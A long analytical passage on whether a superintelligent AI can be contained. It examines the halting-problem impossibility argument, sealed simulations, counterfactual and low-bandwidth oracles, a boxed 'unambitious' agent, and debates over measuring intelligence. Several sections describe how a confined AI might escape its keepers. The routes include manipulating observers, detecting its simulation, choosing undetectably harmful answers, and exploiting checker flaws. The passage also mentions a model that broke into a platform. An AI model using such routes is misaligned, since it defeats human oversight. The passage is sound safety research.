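Alfonseca and colleagues write R for a program and D for its input, which for a superintelligence would be the state of the world. They suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always correctly determines whether running R on D would harm people. Another program, Control(R, D), blocks R if the answer is yes and runs it if the answer is no. They call a machine containable if a control strategy can sort its behaviour this way.

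To show that Harm cannot exist, they take any program T and any input I and build a program called HaltHarm, which has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm people.

Step 2 is an explicit instruction that takes a finite time. Step 1 harms nobody, because they assume that T runs in isolation from the outside world. The computer reaches step 2 only if step 1 finishes, so

$$\text{HaltHarm harms people} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

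The checker can be given HaltHarm, with T and I as HaltHarm's input. It returns a verdict without anyone having to run HaltHarm. If the verdict is "harmful", T halts on I, and if it is "harmless", T runs forever. This works for every T and I, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that, so no perfect harm checker exists. Since Control depends on Harm, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the containment problem is incomputable too.

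They also say that a checker would have to simulate the program to predict its effects. The proof does not need this assumption. It covers any checking method a computer could carry out, including methods that only read the code and methods nobody has thought of.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows in detail that the failure is asymmetric. If a program does something forbidden, running it for long enough will reveal this, and the record of the run proves it. Some safe programs have no comparable proof, because safety covers infinitely many steps and any record covers only finitely many.

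### Where intelligence comes in

T can be any program, and the counterexample HaltHarm does not depend on AI, so the theorem also applies to spreadsheets and phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day and are confident that it won't. They write that it is not obvious whether a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense, and that "computability theory cannot answer this question".

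The theorem does not support the view that a more intelligent system is harder to contain. It also limits the superintelligence, which, like any program, cannot solve the halting problem and so could not infallibly predict what its keepers' software would do.

A cleverer checker would not solve the problem either. Kang and Kim consider a checker guided by a statistical model that proposes likely ways to break a program, perhaps one trained on every attack ever written. A better model will find more of the real flaws within a given budget. But they prove that if the checker always stops, and reports no flaw when it has found none, it will be wrong about infinitely many flawed programs, however good the model is. This is one reason to doubt that any guard, including a superintelligent one, could be perfect.

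### Testing for superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They base this on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The paper's examples of these properties include "harms people" and "displays superintelligence."

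This rules out a scanner that could read any program's code and always tell correctly whether the program is superintelligent. It also rules out a scanner that could always tell whether a program plays legal chess. People still know that Stockfish plays legal chess, because they have examined that particular program.

Someone testing for "singularity-level" AI usually has one machine in mind and can give it a finite list of tasks with deadlines, so whether it beats the best human experts on them is decidable. Rice's theorem also applies only to properties with a sharp yes-or-no definition. "Singularity-level" has no such definition, which is a much bigger obstacle to designing a test than undecidability.

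Keepers who want to relax the restrictions on a system because it seems too weak to be dangerous still cannot rely on tests alone. A machine that does brilliantly on the tasks has shown that it can do them, but one that does badly may do brilliantly on the next task, just as a program that has run for a billion steps may halt at the next step.

### One program or every program

Yampolskiy, who would welcome a proof that containment is impossible, remarks that Alfonseca and colleagues do prove their result, "but only for arbitrary programs". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made the same objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which is perfectly predictable. CSER adds that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet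 people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

A program need not be that trivial to be provably harmless. This one runs forever and even contains an instruction to harm people:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
    if n × n + n is odd, harm people
```

The number n × n + n equals n × (n + 1). One of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, so their product is always even. This short proof shows that the computer never reaches the harmful instruction, which nobody could have established by watching the program run.

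Now change the condition, in the manner of an example from Pérez-Acle:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes, harm people
```

This program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and in November 2026 Pérez-Acle still described the conjecture as open. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$. Pérez-Acle ran a version of the program for a million steps, and it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without doing anything forbidden, but this doesn't prove anything about larger even numbers.

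Both programs are short and easy to read. No one can tell from the undecidability of the general question which kind of program they have. It is therefore fair to answer the theorem by saying "we only need to check one program", but that check may fail.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard small programs can be to analyse. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that halts after writing as many symbols as any halting machine with the same number of internal states. No program can identify the busy beavers among all such machines, and in 2021 even the five-state case was open because nobody had settled the behaviour of about 40 machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) has since settled that case with proofs checked by the program Coq. The six-state case is still open, and according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, solving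 it will require solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a long-unsolved question about whole numbers. The example therefore supports both sides, since people can settle particular cases of an undecidable question but still haven't settled others, even for tiny programs.

Computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that people will design a superintelligence rather than receive one from outer space, so they can choose a design they are able to check. Yampolskiy replies that in practice they probably won't. He notes that a top machine-learning conference might attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. He calculates that even if the safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance that the first general AI came from them would be about 9%, leaving a 91% chance of "an arbitrary AI".

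Attendance at a workshop is a crude measure of who cares about safety. The larger problem is that Yampolskiy's reply uses "arbitrary" to mean a program whose designers paid no attention to safety, whereas in the theorem it means that one checker must be right about every possible program. A program built without attention to safety could be very hard to check, which is a serious worry, but the theorem does not show that a check of one particular program must fail.

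### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

Control must run every harmless program and block every harmful one. A cautious keeper could drop the first requirement and run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Pérez-Acle gives a working example in eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, whose verifier rejects every program it cannot prove safe.

If its proofs are sound, such a checker never approves a harmful program, but it must reject some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a rejected harmless program for any such checker. The program searches for the checker's approval of its own code, does harm if it finds that approval, and otherwise does nothing. A sound checker can't approve the program, because the program would then do harm. The program is therefore harmless, but the checker rejects it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations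 on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, likewise derive limits for checkers that may answer "don't know".

Alfonseca and colleagues claimed in their preprint that containment was impossible. In the 2021 journal version, they narrowed this to "total containment" and accepted approximate solutions, which they said would at best leave an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a checker whose only errors are rejections of harmless programs would let no harmful ones through, though those rejections would make it less useful. Nobody knows whether any program that people can prove safe would do what they want from a superintelligence, and the theorem doesn't address this.

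Pérez-Acle tested how often the difficulty comes up by generating 2.2 million short programs at random. Only 1.6% ever did the forbidden thing, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all of those whose behaviour was known. The difficulty is rare in ordinary programs but certain in programs written to defeat the checker. This is reassuring for most software, but less so for containment, which has to hold even if the system's goals are as bad as possible.

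### Finite machines

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. Whether a program will do harm is decidable for real machines. A program with $m$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^m$ different states. If it receives no new input and has not done harm within $2^m$ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever and never do harm.

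This defeats the theorem in principle but helps very little in practice. A computer that had taken $10^{18}$ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about $4 \times 10^{35}$ steps by now, too few to go through every state of a program with 15 bytes of memory. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) adds that checking any finite computer in this way would take a much bigger one, which would itself need checking.

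A time limit has a similar effect. If a program may run for only an hour, running it in isolation for an hour shows whether it does harm in that time. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives well before the deadline is wrong. People can often check a particular program far faster, as with the program about odd numbers above, by using a proof instead of going through the states one by one.

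### Any program, on any input

Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw the objection that people need to check only restricted kinds of program. They reply that a superintelligence restricted in that way would not be worth having. They assume it must be able to run any program a computer can run, and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They think this is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

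This reply is stronger than it may seem. Imagine a single program that runs any program it receives as input, and suppose one of the instructions it can execute harms people. No checker can tell for every input whether it will do harm, because the input can be any program. Pointing out that a superintelligence is only one program therefore does not remove the problem.

CSER responds that engineers could build the AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. The paper quotes Turing's observation that a person with paper, pencil and enough discipline can carry out any computation, but CSER points out that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in 2026, still argues from Turing's theorem and Gödel's that any sufficiently expressive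 AI will behave unpredictably. Undecidability does not prove this, because a question can be undecidable in general while most of the cases that come up are easy. CSER does accept that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice, and regards this as a great potential source of risk.

### Predicting harm and denying the means

A program that runs whatever it finds in its input can still compute anything that any computer can after the instruction that harms people is removed. It is then harmless on every input, which one can verify by checking that the instruction is gone. Being able to compute anything does not give a program the means to act on the world, so Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that the machine has at least one explicit operation that harms people, which is the assumption containment is meant to make false.

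The proof itself relies on containment working. Step 1 of HaltHarm runs an arbitrary program, which could be a superintelligence, and the proof treats this step as harmless because the program is isolated from the world. The 2021 version introduces the theorem by supposing that people have perfectly contained a superintelligence and want to know whether releasing it would be safe. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a universal test for safe release, but it gives no reason to think that containment would fail.

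A barrier that blocks a forbidden action when the program attempts it does not have to predict anything. Pérez-Acle lists such monitors among the mechanisms that the impossibility results do not rule out. The monitor must work as designed, which engineers can increasingly prove by machine. It also needs a description of the forbidden action that a machine can recognise, which is easy to provide for opening a network connection but not for giving the keepers advice that will ruin them in ten years. For a superintelligence that talks to people, recognising harm is probably the harder problem, and it would be hard even if every question about programs were decidable.

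The theorem matters most when the system's output is a program for people to run outside containment, such as a design for its successor. The operators must then judge code that the system may have written to defeat their checker. They can still refuse to run any program that lacks a proof of safety. But the proof would have to cover the successor's behavior on every input it might receive, under a definition of harm precise enough for a computer to check, and nobody has written such a definition.

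## The argument that containment can work if the system is restricted

Neither the capability gap nor the halting problem rules out a simple enough barrier, and several researchers have asked what a system behind one could still do for people. Every proposal gives up some usefulness for safety. Researchers disagree about how much usefulness remains and how far the safety depends on the system's goals.

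### A sealed world

The strictest proposal is Chalmers's "leakproof singularity", which he presented at a 2009 conference. In *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, Wood (2009) reported four rules from the talk: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, give no external input, and go slow. In *The Matrix*, a red pill takes a character out of the simulation. Inside the simulation, AI+ systems could design their successors over many generations, perhaps reaching AI++, while people watched and decided whether any were safe to release.

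The ban on input is meant to prevent persuasion. A system that had read human texts could model human psychology and work out what would make its observers let it out. It could then influence them through its behavior as they watched, even without talking to them. Chalmers therefore wanted the system to have no information about people and no hint that anyone had designed its world. He admitted that the design itself would reveal some information.

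In his 2010 paper, David Chalmers concluded that nobody could make such a simulation fully leakproof, because it would be pointless unless it revealed something, and any information it revealed would reach people who could let the AI out. He thought this would defeat attempts to confine an AI++, writing that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

The dilemma does not establish that last step, because the amount of information that leaks also matters. Someone who watches a simulated civilisation for years learns far more than someone who reads a single number. Chalmers did not ask how much would leak, and the later proposals start from that question.

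The ban on input also makes the system less useful. It cannot cure our diseases without information about our world, including the human body. It could still do mathematics, which is presumably the same in every world.

Chalmers was more hopeful about AI and AI+. He expected at least an initial period in which people could observe such systems without giving them control, and he thought this almost certainly safer than building them with bodies in the physical world. He also saw an advantage in the fact that a simulation can run no faster than its hardware, which would slow any intelligence explosion. If the systems seemed benign, people could allow limited communication first, and later access to the physical world and to the systems' own code. If not, people could leave them isolated or slow the simulation down. He was reluctant to switch the simulation off, because that would be a form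 of genocide if the systems were conscious.

A commenter on Wood's report doubted that the seal would hold even then. Ordinary programs have often detected that they were running inside a simulated computer, and a world complex enough to grow an AI would need constant outside maintenance, which is a kind of input.

### An AI that only answers questions

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom considered an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Even if it cannot escape, an oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers.

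*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and values nothing above escape, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. Without further restrictions, the oracle would give that answer.

One of their two remedies is the counterfactual oracle. Every time it answers a question, there is a small chance that nobody will ever see the answer. In those cases an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, scores the answer and rewards the oracle. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

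$$R = I_E \times S(F, o),$$

where $F$ is the quantity people asked about, $o$ is the answer, $S$ is a score that is highest on average when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$, and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there are readers. The oracle does best by answering accurately for the case in which nobody reads it.

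Predicting what would happen if nobody saw the prediction does not quite answer the question people wanted answered. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Hidden predictions had no effect on profits. When people saw a prediction, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. For a company on course to make 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. With training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

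The design therefore suits questions whose answers stay the same whether or not people know them. It also needs a way to score the hidden answers. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if people still test the treatment when the answer is hidden.

A deeper limitation of the counterfactual oracle is that it depends partly on alignment. It is safe only if this reward is its only goal. If training gave it some other goal, it could pursue that goal through the answers people do read.

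### Counting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is closer to containment in the strict sense. The keepers list the permitted answers in advance, leaving out any that might lead to an escape, and the oracle can only choose from that list.

Suppose researchers have a library of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ chemical compounds and want to know which is most likely to treat a certain disease. The answer takes exactly 20 bits. If 100 people spend a minute on each compound and work eight hours a day, they can review the whole library in about 22 working days. They can remove the known poisons and decide beforehand how to test whichever compound the oracle picks. The oracle then cannot send them anything they have not already considered.

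A page of text is a different matter. It has about 3,000 characters, and each character of English carries roughly one bit of information, since the surrounding text makes most letters easy to guess. That still leaves about

$$2^{3000} \approx 10^{903}$$

possible pages, and the observable universe contains only around $10^{80}$ atoms. Nobody can consider the pages in advance, so the keepers have to judge each one after it arrives, by which time someone has read it.

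Looking at every answer beforehand also has a weakness, because the keepers can judge the compounds only by what they know. Suppose one compound in the library causes a fatal illness twenty years later and no available test would reveal this. Researchers choosing at random would pick it about once in a million tries, but a hostile oracle that knew about it could pick it every time. In general, an answer of $n$ bits can make a disaster at most $2^n$ times as likely as a random choice from the same list would. This limit holds for any goals and any level of intelligence, but at 20 bits it is reassuring only if random choices are extremely safe.

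Asking several questions weakens a limit on the length of each answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine keepers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. The keepers could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half would come from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody would have checked the combinations. Similarly, fifty 20-bit answers add up to 1,000 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider repeated use safe only if people can settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question, and if the oracle cares only about its current answer. The second condition is again about the oracle's goals, so keepers who want a guarantee that does not depend on goals have to limit the total number of bits they ever receive.

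### Answers that nobody has to trust

A long answer can be safe to accept if people can check it without trusting its author. The clearest case is a proof in a language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He had produced it with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Chinese science news site 科学网 (2026) reports in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* that the version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge judged it too long to publish.

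The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof within a day. They checked that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that no flaw in the kernel had let a false step through. Dozens of researchers compiled the code independently. To check for kernel flaws, the communities ran the proof through several separately written checkers, two of which have formal proofs of their own correctness. Nobody had to trust Claude or follow its reasoning to make these checks. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that the checks also do not explain the proof.

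A confined system could work in much the same way. The keepers would choose the statement, put the checker inside the enclosure with the system, and let out only the verdict, which is a single bit however long the proof is. If the checker is sound, the system cannot get the verdict "proved" for a false statement, whatever its goals are. It can only withhold a proof. The remaining risk is that a superintelligent system could find a flaw in the checker, so it would be better to use several checkers.

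Claude was not confined in this way. Alpöge guided it through months of work, and its code is public. The system behind another famous result of 2026 had even more freedom. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents showed that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they sent one another 2.7 million messages. OpenAI monitored and isolated them but did not limit them to short answers.

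These proofs show that an extremely valuable answer can be checked without trusting the AI, but not that a system confined to giving verdicts could have found it. Code and a stored library could be kept inside the enclosure, but in both projects people also guided the work using what the AI had written so far.

Mathematicians also want more than a verdict. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects it to take years to distil the ideas from Alpöge's code. Anyone who does so will have to study a vast amount of AI-written text, which is the kind of wide channel that limiting the AI to a verdict was meant to avoid.

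### A boxed agent with nothing to gain outside

Another approach lets the system write freely but removes its incentive to influence the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019; AAAI 2020) proves that this is possible under certain assumptions.

Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and at each step the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's only aim is to maximise its expected total reward for the current episode,

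$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m\right],$$

where $m$ is the number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing.

Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to do something that would eventually give the agent control of the world. The operator could act on this only after leaving the room, and by then all the rewards the agent is trying to maximize would be final, so the plan would gain it nothing. MIRI argues that almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to seek power, but this agent's goal covers only what happens before the door opens.

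The agent also has to learn from experience that outside events cannot affect its reward. This is hard because two hypotheses fit its experience equally well. The reward could be the number that the operator enters, or it could be the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody might alter later. If the agent believed the second, it would have a reason to persuade the operator to arrange the tampering.

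Cohen and colleagues deal with this by having the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that needs $\ell$ units of memory gets a starting weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, ten extra units reduce the weight about a thousandfold. Hypotheses in which outside events affect the reward should get less weight, because keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory. Cohen and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually abandons such hypotheses for good approaches 1. They also prove that the agent comes to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes but less and less often.

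The result rests on four main assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- The agent's initial hypotheses include the true one.
- Any accurate hypothesis in which the agent can gain from affecting the outside world takes more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The third is the least certain. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for it from a public leaderboard of learning programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments, but they present this only as a proof of concept.

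The theorem also guarantees nothing about how the agent behaves before it has settled on the right hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Nobody could run the agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a huge number of alternatives, but Cohen and colleagues hope its design will carry over to practical systems.

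The most important assumption for containment is that the agent, by definition, seeks only reward in the current episode. A system trained by ordinary methods might acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode. The sealed room would then contain its influence only until the operator left with its advice. The theorem shows that a barrier can work together with a suitable goal, which can be much simpler than the whole of human values, but not that the barrier would work alone.

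### What restriction costs

MIRI objects that companies build AI to change the world, and so will give it access. This objection applies to all these designs, because running a company or caring for a patient requires more than choosing from a list.

Defenders can reply that a restricted system only has to be more useful than a weaker AI that needs no containment, and one good lead on a drug could meet that standard. Cohen and colleagues expect more from their agent because it can write at length. They speculate that, with enough relevant data, it could propose groundbreaking cancer research even if its mentor knew little about cancer.

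However, longer answers bring back the problem of trust. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has an incentive to be convincing, and that it will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. They do not consider this dangerous, because an operator who finds an error can come back better informed and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. That works for errors found early, but it is less reassuring for a treatment whose harm takes twenty years to appear.

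Correct answers can have unwanted effects too. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and make the prediction come true. In such cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke write, the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". A true answer can also do damage just because people know it. If a checker confirmed that a widely used encryption method is easy to break, criminals would learn where to look just as banks learned they had to replace it.

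Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking questions whose best answer does not change when it is published. This excludes much of politics and finance, where the AI's advice might be most useful. The rule does not guard against the encryption case, where the answer is the same whether or not anyone knows it. In that case, the keepers can only decide not to ask or keep the answer secret.

### Buying time

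Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats restrictions as a temporary aid. He does not expect them to contain a superintelligence forever, so people must use the time to give it values they can accept. He distinguishes capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which gives it suitable goals and is roughly what others call alignment. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to part of the book, lists several kinds of capability control, including boxing, "stunting" the system by limiting its abilities or information, and tripwires that shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

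According to a summary of Bostrom's book on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he thinks people must apply their chosen methods before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may have a decisive advantage over them. Stunting could in principle keep the AI below that point, but the right degree is hard to find, because too much makes the system useless and slightly too little may leave it able to improve itself beyond its keepers' control.

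The reading group's guide raises the same worry about competition as Vinge. Restrictions seem only to stall a superintelligence, so an unrestricted one could overtake it as soon as somebody else is less careful. Chalmers likewise expected financial, intellectual and military rivalry to push people to ignore such constraints. One participant in the reading group complained that people who discuss these methods keep saying "we", when politics always includes a "them".

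The guide also suggests that this view may be too pessimistic, because a restricted AI might be almost as useful as an unrestricted one with good goals, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation. It is uncertain how much a restricted AI could help with alignment. It could safely supply proofs, but nobody has yet expressed "this AI will do what people want" in a form that a machine can check.

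Competition limits how long people will be willing to keep using a barrier, though it does not weaken the barrier itself. A laboratory that is a year ahead of its rivals can tolerate restrictions that delay it by a year. Once that lead is gone, it has to loosen them, accept second place, or persuade its rivals to adopt limits as well.

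## The argument that there is no such level to contain

Some critics think the question of containment rests on a mistaken assumption, that there is a level of intelligence a machine could reach. If they are right, one of the three open senses of "singularity-level" loses its meaning, but the other two still make sense and most of the worry about containment remains.

### One ladder, or none

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney respond to Altman's July remark by arguing that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns by acting, whereas a language model has no body and nothing at stake. The model outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at things any child can do, so they think it makes no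 sense to ask whether humans or language models are more intelligent.

Riemer and Peter also deny that current models improve themselves. Training fixes a model's internal settings, so the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July did not change as a result. Models do produce training data and write code for their developers, but people start every round of training. Still, fixed settings matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest. Recursive self-improvement only requires an AI to do the work that makes its successors more capable, and a model can do that without changing itself. How much people still contribute to that work matters more.

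The essayist Mike Brock makes a narrower objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026). He borrows a test from the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that the amounts of a real quantity have an order and also add up. Length passes the test, because two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but nobody has shown that intelligence passes it. An IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of a group, on a scale with no zero, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compares this to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. The step from topaz to corundum about doubles the hardness, while the next step, from corundum to diamond, about quadruples it.

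This objection is strongest against AI++, because Chalmers's comparison with a mouse is meaningless if levels of intelligence can be ranked but have no distances between them. The other two senses require only a ranking within each field, or one measure chosen beforehand. Toner (2026) similarly advises replacing the vague term "artificial general intelligence" with a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research.

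Containment doesn't require measuring amounts either. The Mohs scale ranks minerals without measuring how much harder one is than another, and that ranking is enough to predict whether a diamond will scratch its box. Keepers likewise need to know whether a system can get past their particular barrier. Without a ladder, the system's overall level is a poor guide to that. A system that fails at a child's task could still beat every expert at finding flaws in software, which may be enough to escape if the barrier is made of software. Uneven abilities therefore support Riemer and Peter on the ladder, but they also mean that keepers can't rely on a threshold below which a system is safe.

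### A single number for any machine

There has been one serious attempt to put every possible machine on the same scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, agreed that IQ would not do, because it compares a person with a population, and the population of machines keeps changing and may differ in performance by many orders of magnitude. They wanted an absolute measure that would work equally well for a fly, a person or a chatbot. Their verbal definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formula is

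$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, meaning anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a market. The set $E$ contains every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with rewards scaled so that their total never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason animal psychologists do. Nobody can explain the task to a rat, so the experimenter gives it food when it does well.

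$K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one millionth, so simple environments dominate the sum. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The weights add up to no more than 1, so every agent scores between 0 and 1.

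No computer can calculate the score exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and even a single term depends on $K$, which is not computable in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one for the job requires knowing what every shorter program does, including whether the ones still running will ever stop, which is the halting problem again. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable". A computer can produce estimates that approach the true value, but nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are.

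A more awkward problem is that program length depends on the programming language. Suppose there were only three environments, a maze, a card game and a market, and their shortest programs took 2, 3 and 4 bits. An agent that mastered only the maze would score

$$\tfrac{1}{4} = 0.25,$$

and an agent that mastered the card game and the market would score

$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.19.$$

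In another language, the maze might take 4 bits and the market 2. The maze agent would then score about 0.06 and its rival about 0.38, so their ranking would reverse even though neither agent had changed. For real environments, switching languages changes the lengths by a limited amount, but that can still be enough to reorder two agents.

Others object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

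The formula shows that a single scale for all machines is coherent, which Riemer and Peter do not accept. It does not answer Brock's objection, because a number that depends on someone's choice of weights does not prove that intelligence is a quantity. He objects in the same way to defining general AI by the profits it earns, which makes it a quantity only because money is one. The objection would also apply to log-perplexity, OpenAI's suggested measure, if anyone treated it as an amount of intelligence.

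### A ceiling, and who would see the explosion

The scale also has a maximum. Hutter's later paper, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), discusses AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction gets the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI, so real machines can approach the maximum but never reach it. Hutter writes that, at face value, this rules out an intelligence explosion.

Hutter explains the idea with games. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, nothing could be more intelligent than a player who never loses, however fast its computer ran. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but searching every line of play to the end is infeasible, so programs only get closer to it. Suppose a chess program's intelligence $I$ rises towards a maximum of 1, so that there is no explosion on this scale. If we instead measure intelligence as $1/(1-I)$, the same program's score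 goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as $I$ goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, and it grows without limit as $I$ approaches 1. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible for chess, but he adds that the real world is vastly richer and intelligence in it may have no upper limit.

A ceiling on intelligence would help the people containing a machine only if humans were already near it. In that case, machines could differ from people only in speed and information, and people could record them and follow their reasoning in slow motion. Hutter doubts that humans are so close to the top but says he "cannot rule it out". He also points out that small differences near a ceiling might still decide who survives. Chess supports this point, since a player slightly nearer to perfect play can win nearly every game.

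Hutter also asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. If the minds and their surroundings speed up together, the insiders notice nothing except that the world outside seems to slow down. Outsiders see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it. For a while they can study recordings, but they fall further behind. Eventually they can measure only crude physical properties, and the activity may look like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. An intelligence explosion might therefore happen without either group observing it as one.

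A fast society of ordinary minds would also baffle outsiders, which makes unpredictability an even worse test of "singularity-level" than it first appeared. Keepers could limit matter, energy and computing power, which are quantities on any account, without measuring intelligence. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which the computers take over more and more matter. He calls the inward kind interesting and the outward kind a threat, because outsiders would have to compete for resources with superior minds and could probably only flee. He even thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible in a virtual world with fixed computing power, though he gives little argument for this.

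### An explosion without a general scale

Chalmers anticipated the objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires one capacity, G, that amplifies itself, and another, H, that people care about and that increases with G. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

To amplify itself, G has to meet two conditions. People must be able to build a system with more G than they have. Further along the chain, whenever one system has more G than another by some ratio, the best system it can build must be ahead by at least the same ratio. If the first machine has $\delta$ times as much G as its human makers, then after $n$ generations

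$$G_n \ge \delta^n \, G_0,$$

as long as each machine builds the best successor it can. With $\delta = 1.1$, a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations. H may lag behind. If a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, it would take up to 73.

The philosopher David Thorstad separately disputes that growth would keep up such a pace. Chalmers's reply mostly answers the objection that there is no single scale. It does not fully answer Brock's objection, because ratios of G make sense only if G comes in amounts, and "10% more programming ability" is no clearer than "10% more intelligence". One could instead count something, such as how many tasks from a fixed list a system completes in a day. The argument would then be about that count, and somebody would have to show that raising it raised anything else.

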